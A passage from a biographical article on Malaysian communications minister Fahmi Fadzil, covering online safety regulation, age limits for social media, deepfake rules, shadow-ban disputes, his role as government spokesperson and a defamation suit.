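His comparison leaves out 2023, when Malaysia ranked 73rd. Each index mainly describes the previous calendar year, so that rank reflects 2022, almost all of it before Fahmi took office, and the fall to 107th reflects his first full year as minister. The comparison with 2021 is also weak because the organisation changed its method in 2022 and advised readers to be careful when comparing ranks across the change.

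Malaysia recovered to 88th in 2025, still 15 places below its 2023 position. A country's rank also depends on how other countries do, so these changes don't measure Fahmi's policies alone.

### The Online Safety Act

Licensing decided which platforms the MCMC could regulate, and the Online Safety Act 2025 set out what they had to do. Parliament passed the Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Free Malaysia Today's *What the Online Safety Act changes and how it works* (2026), one aim was to end the inconsistency caused by each platform handling harmful content under its own internal policy. Fahmi argued that the Act moved the country from reacting to online harm towards preventing it, according to Astro Awani's *Malaysia perkukuh tadbir urus digital untuk bina kepercayaan, daya tahan* (2026).

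The Act applies to licensed services, not individual users. Services must reduce the risk of exposure to harmful content, protect children and publish a safety plan, or face penalties of up to RM10 million. When a user reports content, the service must acknowledge the report within an hour and assess it within another twelve. The deadlines that follow, as listed by Rahmat Lim, are shortest for "priority" content, meaning child sexual abuse material and financial fraud.

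| Step | Priority content | Other harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Hide for 24 hours | Immediately | Within 4 hours, unless the service dismisses the report |
| Remove permanently, if confirmed | Within 1 hour | Within 12 hours |
| Restore, if not confirmed | Within 1 hour | Within 4 hours |
| Answer a user who challenges the decision | Within 5 days | Within 7 days |

Such short deadlines encourage services to hide content before reviewing it, and a false report can take down a lawful post for a day. The regulations offer some protection by also setting deadlines for restoring content, and a service that misses either kind of deadline can be fined up to RM1 million.

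Two days after the Online Safety Act took effect, Fahmi said that Meta, TikTok's owner ByteDance and Telegram had not yet responded to its enforcement, according to Scoop.my's *Digital platforms yet to respond to Online Safety Act enforcement* (2026).

### No accounts for under-16s

Fahmi came to support the age limit gradually. When a senator asked him in March 2025 whether the government would regulate access by age, he replied that most platforms already set a minimum of 13 because of an American law, and that Malaysia needed more analysis before making its own rule, according to Human Resources Online (2026). By November he wanted every platform to verify identities by mid-2026 and to freeze the accounts of children under 16 until they were old enough. Free Malaysia Today's *Govt wants social media platforms to roll out eKYC systems* (2025) reported that he based this timetable on successful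 measures in countries such as Australia, although Australia's own ban did not start until 10 December and so had no results yet.

On 4 March 2026 Fahmi announced that under-16s would no longer be able to open their own social media accounts, although parents could run accounts for them. He explained the distinction the following month in *Fahmi reiterates push for upcoming social media age limit restriction* (2026), saying that strangers can contact a child directly through an unsupervised account, which exposes the child to grooming and harassment.

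The rule took effect on 1 June 2026. Its legal basis is a Child Protection Code, which the MCMC issued under section 80 of the Online Safety Act, as Rahmat Lim's *MCMC issues Risk Mitigation Code and Child Protection Code* (2026) explained. New users must prove their age with an official document, such as a national identity card (MyKad) or passport. Platforms had up to six months to introduce the checks for existing users, according to The Star's *New online safety laws aimed at protecting youths are coming into force* (2026). Users found to be under 16 would get a month to save their photographs and videos before losing their accounts. Free Malaysia Today's *MCMC enforces new social media age verification rules* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube among the platforms covered.

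JURIST's *Critics raise concerns over Malaysia enforcing social media ban* (2026) reported that some critics objected to cutting children off from useful services. The more troublesome objection concerned adults, because platforms must check their ages too in order to identify children. In September, SoyaCincau's *Malaysia Social Media Ban* (2026) raised the possibility that these checks would create new privacy and security risks for all users.

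Fahmi answered the privacy objection in parliament on 24 June. He said platforms had to verify users' ages but not their identities, could collect only the data they needed for this, and had to dispose of it afterwards (BusinessToday, *Fahmi Assures Social Media Age Verification Mechanism Secure And Practical*, 2026). He called the policy "Wait Until 16" and described it as a delay rather than a permanent ban.

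The distinction between checking age and checking identity is weak, because a company that inspects an identity card sees a name and number as well as a date of birth. Fahmi's November 2025 plan had used the banking term "electronic Know-Your-Customer", which means an identity check. The duty to delete the data protects users better than this distinction does, but they have to trust each company to obey it.

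In August, ten weeks after the ban became law in June, The Star's *Malaysia was confident in its social media ban* (2026) reported that the companies had baulked at checking government documents, apparently over privacy, and that children were still on TikTok. The six-month period for checking existing users ended around the start of December.

### Deepfakes, labels and Grok

A second code, the Risk Mitigation Code, came into force on the same day as the age limit and contains the ministry's main rule on deepfakes. Platforms must have a way of labelling manipulated content, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Begins Enforcing Social Media Age Verification Rules* (2026). They must also verify advertisers' identities with official documents before carrying paid advertisements for goods and services. The identity check may do more against fraud than the labelling rule, since a swindler who fakes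 a celebrity's endorsement has little reason to label it but still needs to buy the advertisement.

In January 2026, before the codes existed, the MCMC resorted to blocking Grok, the chatbot built into X, because users were making sexual images of real people without their consent. It restored access less than two weeks later, after X added safeguards. X was apparently too small to fall under the licensing rules, so the MCMC probably could not rely on the duties in the new Act.

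Fahmi has argued for patience on AI more broadly. At a festival in Putrajaya on 18 November 2026, he compared the government to Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, a powerful state that people trust to keep order and protect them. He said rules were coming slowly because the government was being careful. According to Astro Awani's *Kerajaan komited lindungi rakyat Malaysia, manfaatkan sepenuhnya faedah ekonomi AI* (2026), he also admitted that nobody knew how AI would change in the next three to six months, while passing a law could take a ministry up to two years. He wanted evidence that public incentives for using AI brought real benefits.

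His ministry had already found a quicker way by using codes. The MCMC began consulting on its two codes in February 2026 and had them in force by June. A code can only fill in the details of an existing Act, but an Act already covers AI-made content on large platforms. The two-year delay is a bigger obstacle for matters outside that Act, such as AI's effects on jobs, which Fahmi also raised in the speech.

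### Shadow bans and recommendation algorithms

In early December 2026 Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, UMNO's president and a deputy prime minister, complained that platforms were secretly limiting the reach of posts about him, a practice known as a "shadow ban". He hinted that someone he called "daddy" might be upset at getting less attention online. Fahmi replied on 2 December that the MCMC had no power under its governing Act to order such a ban. He said it could only request takedowns, and checks so far had found no such requests about Zahid (Free Malaysia Today, *MCMC has no power to order shadow bans, says Fahmi*, 2026).

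The next day he offered another explanation. He said TikTok and Meta had told the ministry that their algorithms kept changing, so a post's views could collapse without anyone having restricted it (Haizan, 2026, *Malaysia Perlu Pertimbang Undang-Undang Beri Pengguna Pilihan Ketepikan Algoritma Media Sosial*). This is plausible, but it comes from the companies, and outsiders cannot easily tell a hidden restriction from a change in the algorithm.

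Fahmi also understated the MCMC's powers if he meant to describe all the laws it enforces. Under the Online Safety Act, it can order network providers to block harmful content hosted outside the licensed services. He said on 3 December that the government had not directed platforms to alter their algorithms, but since June the MCMC's rules have required them to adjust their recommendation systems to show users less child sexual abuse material, pornography and financial fraud. His statement can still be true of political content, the subject of Zahid's complaint.

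He made that statement while proposing that Malaysia consider a law letting users bypass the platforms' algorithms and choose what they see. He cited allegations that someone had manipulated algorithms to favour a candidate in Brazil's recent elections, but said Malaysia had detected nothing similar. His model was Australia's legislation, which the country's high commissioner had told him about, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia should consider law on social media algorithms, says Fahmi* (2026).

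Fahmi spoke of the Australian measure as existing law, probably prematurely. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Australian government moves ahead with algorithm opt-out legislation* that on 24 November it was still a bill and had just advanced in the Senate. The bill would make platforms show users a pop-up offering to turn the algorithm off, with fines of up to A$109 million. Most experts would have preferred the algorithm to be off until a user turns it on, according to Pearlman (2026) in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. Their objection matters even more for Fahmi, who wants to protect elections from outside manipulation, because an opt-out would not protect voters who leave the algorithm on.

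## Speaking for the government and the party, 2022 to 2026

### The spokesperson's job

Anwar made Fahmi government spokesperson in mid-January 2023, about six weeks after Fahmi joined the Cabinet. According to Bernama's *Fahmi appointed as government spokesman* (2023), Fahmi confirmed the appointment on 31 January and said Anwar had given the directive at a Cabinet meeting two weeks earlier. Some biographical summaries wrongly date the appointment to the December 2023 reshuffle.

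The Cabinet normally met on Wednesdays, and Fahmi was to lead the press conference afterwards whenever Anwar could not. Journalists could also ask him to confirm a story, and he would pass the question to the right ministry. He planned to talk to broadcasters about covering government activities in more detail, because he thought ministries put out plenty of information without considering how effectively they delivered it.

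Fahmi immediately had to defend Anwar's appointment of his own daughter, Nurul Izzah, as senior adviser on economics and finance. Critics called it nepotism. Fahmi, who had once worked for her, told reporters that she was one of several advisers, and that they were unpaid, had no part in policy and had no authority even to call a meeting. His answer covered her formal powers, but the critics were also worried about the informal influence she could have as the prime minister's daughter.

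### State, party and coalition

Fahmi kept his posts as PKR's information chief and Pakatan Harapan's communications director. Ministers in parliamentary systems often hold party office, and a government spokesperson's work is partly political. The day after the December 2023 reshuffle, for example, Fahmi praised the new Cabinet in response to PAS's information chief, Ahmad Fadhli Shaari, who had called it disappointing. Bernama's *New Unity Govt Cabinet Has Ability To Boost Nation's Economy* (2023) quoted Fahmi as government spokesperson, but he was also a member of that Cabinet and Ahmad Fadhli's counterpart in PKR.

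The combination is more awkward in his case because his ministry oversees Bernama, RTM and the MCMC. In January 2023 he said that Bernama, RTM and the government's Information Department must help to explain Madani, Anwar's slogan for his programme. This is ordinary work for an information department, but a news agency and a broadcaster also have to cover the opposition. Audiences may trust that coverage less if the same organisations promote the prime minister's slogan.

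Early in the job, Fahmi drew criticism for questioning the findings of a survey on the government's first 100 days, which ended in early March 2023. He may have had good grounds for doubting the survey, but as the government's spokesperson he also had an interest in a better result. He also accused some social media platforms of helping to promote fake news, and the platforms had to bear in mind that he oversaw their regulator.

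Party rivalry adds to the difficulty. In July 2026 Fahmi campaigned for Pakatan Harapan in the Negeri Sembilan state election, where Barisan Nasional, its partner in the federal government, was cooperating with Perikatan Nasional. In December he answered Zahid's complaint about shadow bans by vouching for a regulator under his own ministry. Zahid is president of UMNO, which had worked with Pakatan Harapan's opponents in the July election, and someone outside the ministry could have given him a more convincing assurance.

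### The mosque in Kuang

On 30 July 2023, nine days after The 1975's performance at the Good Vibes Festival, Fahmi stopped to pray at the Nurul Yaqin mosque in Kuang, Selangor. The state election campaign had begun the day before, and voting was on 12 August. A member of the mosque committee asked him to explain what had happened at the festival.

The police inspector who investigated the incident, Muhammad Fiadhi Fadzil, later described a video of it to the High Court. According to Bernama's *FAHMI DID NOT DELIVER POLITICAL SPEECH AT MOSQUE* (2026), he said Fahmi declined several times to speak, but the committee member handed him a microphone. Fahmi then explained why he had cancelled the concert and said nothing else.

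A picture of him speaking spread online with a caption claiming that he was giving a political speech. The allegation was serious in Selangor, where the Sultan is the head of Islam and has forbidden politics in mosques. Fahmi eventually sued three people over posts from 31 July and 1 August, which he said accused him of campaigning in a mosque and defying the Sultan:

- Mohd Fauzan Madzlan, who ran a Facebook page called N13 Kuang. He had stood for PAS in the Kuang state seat in 2018 and lost to Pakatan Harapan, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Facebook user admits Fahmi did not give political speech in mosque* (2026).
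- Wan Muhammad Azri Wan Deris, a political influencer known as Papagomo.
- Ahmad Dusuki Abd Rani, an independent preacher.

By 2 August police had said that the speech had no political element. The Selangor Islamic Religious Council reached the same conclusion, and neither body took further action. Fahmi filed his claims over the social media posts on 5 September, asking for damages and an injunction against repeating the allegations.

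Ahmad Dusuki filed a counterclaim, which the High Court struck out in May 2024 because it disclosed no reasonable cause of action. The court also ordered him to pay Fahmi RM5,000 in costs, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Court allows Fahmi’s bid to strike out counterclaim by independent preacher* (2024).

Two of the cases ended on 6 April 2026, the first day set for trial. In a consent judgment, Fauzan accepted that the speech was neither a political campaign nor politically motivated and regretted any misunderstanding, as Bernama's *Fauzan Regrets False Claim, Admits Fahmi Fadzil Did Not Deliver Political Speech* (2026) reported. Fahmi withdrew the suit, and each side bore its own costs.

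Wan Azri settled through a joint statement that also said the speech was not political. Both sides promised to say nothing beyond the statement, according to Bernama's *Case Settled, Papagomo Shouldn't Have Defamed Fahmi In First Place* (2026). Within a day, Fahmi was taking legal advice on whether Wan Azri's latest comments had broken the terms, according to Bernama's *Fahmi's Lawyers Review Papagomo's Posts After Settlement Of Defamation Suit* (2026).

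Fahmi said the two settlements had cleared his name. Like his own retraction in 2011, they are weaker evidence than he implied, because people also settle to avoid a trial. The police conclusion is stronger evidence, because the inspector had watched the video and police had reached the same view before Fahmi sued anyone.

Ahmad Dusuki did not settle, and Fahmi testified on 7 April that the preacher's posts had damaged his reputation as a member of parliament and a minister. Bernama's *Defamatory Words Damaged My Reputation As MP, Minister* (2026) reports that Fahmi denied giving a political speech or a religious talk, the latter of which would have required a teaching permit.

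The next day Ahmad Dusuki admitted that he had not contacted Fahmi or his office before posting, but maintained that the posts had not spread widely or harmed Fahmi's reputation. In 2011 a blogger had made much the same argument in defence of Fahmi's own tweet. Under Malaysian law, this argument mainly affects the size of an award, because someone suing over a written statement does not have to prove actual harm.

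Ahmad Dusuki's lawyer also tried to narrow what the police had established. He got the inspector to agree that the investigation had centred on whether Fahmi gave a political speech, and that merely speaking was different. The inspector had also found no grounds for a charge under section 4A(1) of the Election Offences Act, but that provision covers stirring up ill will or hostility to influence voters, which a political speech need not do.

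According to Fahmi's claim, the posts accused him of campaigning. If the video shows what the inspector described, Fahmi gave a reluctant answer about a cancelled concert, which falls well short of campaigning. It was still political in the loose sense that applies to any minister who defends a disputed decision in front of voters two weeks before an election.

Both sides closed their cases on 8 April, and the court set 9 July for oral submissions. The court had apparently not given judgment by early December 2026. Much of the published account of the trial comes from Bernama, an agency under Fahmi's ministry, although Bernama also reported Ahmad Dusuki's evidence.

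### The party vote and the apology

Fahmi had been appointed PKR's information chief, but in May 2025 he was elected to the party's central leadership council. He came first of 104 candidates for 20 seats, with 4,811 votes, ahead of Adam Adli and Chan Ming Kai. His defeat in 2022 had been for a higher office, the vice-presidency. In the 2025 election, Nurul Izzah also defeated Rafizi Ramli to become deputy president.

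PKR then did poorly in state elections in 2026, probably including the one in Negeri Sembilan. During that campaign, Khairy Jamaluddin, a former health minister, said that Barisan Nasional's cooperation with Perikatan Nasional was a signal to Pakatan Harapan to be more sensitive to Malay issues. Fahmi asked whether Khairy was saying that the coalition had no Malay Muslims, according to The Star's *Fahmi to KJ* (2026). His sharp reply did not answer the criticism, because a coalition with many Malay members can still lose touch with Malay voters.

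On 16 August Fahmi bowed to a crowd of thousands at PKR's annual congress and apologised. Morden and Nantha Kumar (2026), in *'Emotions over performance', Fahmi apologises to PKR after poor results*, reported that he was sorry for perceived weaknesses in communicating the government's successes to voters. Several leaders and delegates had already spoken about the causes of the poor results.

Fahmi was the party's information chief and the government's spokesperson, so he was taking responsibility for his own work. In January 2023 he had complained that ministries paid too little attention to how they delivered information, and three and a half years later he was apologising for much the same weakness. But his explanation also suited the government, because it assumed that the successes were real and that voters had not heard about them.

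The phrase "emotions over performance" in the headline suggests a different explanation, that voters put their feelings ahead of the government's record. If that was the main problem, publicising the record better might not have helped much. Khairy's criticism was even less comfortable, since it suggested that the coalition needed to change its approach to Malay issues as well as its publicity.

### Governing to the end of the term

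The state elections raised doubts about whether parties that opposed each other locally could keep governing together nationally. Fahmi addressed this in September in two of his roles. On 20 September, MalaysiaGazette's *Pelbagai penjajaran politik tidak mustahil berlaku* (2026) quoted him as Pakatan Harapan's communications director. He said that each state had its own political dynamics, so recent developments did not all follow the same pattern, and that various alignments were possible.

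Four days later he said he was confident that the Cabinet would remain professional, preserve political stability and carry out its responsibilities until the end of its term, according to The Star's *Cabinet committed to political stability, governing until term ends, says Fahmi* (2026). Parliament's term runs until December 2027, but his statement did not bind Anwar, who could still ask the King to dissolve it early.

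### Anthony Loke's leave

Less than seven weeks later, on 10 November, the transport minister, Anthony Loke, resigned in protest after the High Court allowed the former prime minister Najib Razak to serve the rest of a corruption sentence under house arrest. Loke is secretary-general of the Democratic Action Party (DAP), PKR's ally in Pakatan Harapan. Najib led UMNO when he was prime minister.

Anwar did not accept the resignation. On 25 November he said he had yet to make a final decision, and suggested that Loke take leave in the meantime. On 2 December he announced that the King had instructed Loke to resume his duties. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Agong titah Loke sambung tugas sebagai menteri pengangkutan* (2026), Anwar had proposed this to the King that Monday.

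Loke was absent when the Cabinet met on 4 December. Fahmi said at the press conference afterwards that the King had decreed that Loke should return, but that ministers had heard at the meeting that he was still on leave (Dzulqarnain, 2026, *Loke still on leave, cabinet not informed of return date*). Anwar had given them this information and told them that Loke would not attend.

Fahmi had good reason to keep to these facts. As government spokesperson he represented a Cabinet that included UMNO, and as Pakatan Harapan's communications director he represented a coalition that included Loke's party. Defending or criticising the protest would have offended one of them. When reporters asked when Loke would officially report for duty, Fahmi said the Cabinet had not discussed it.
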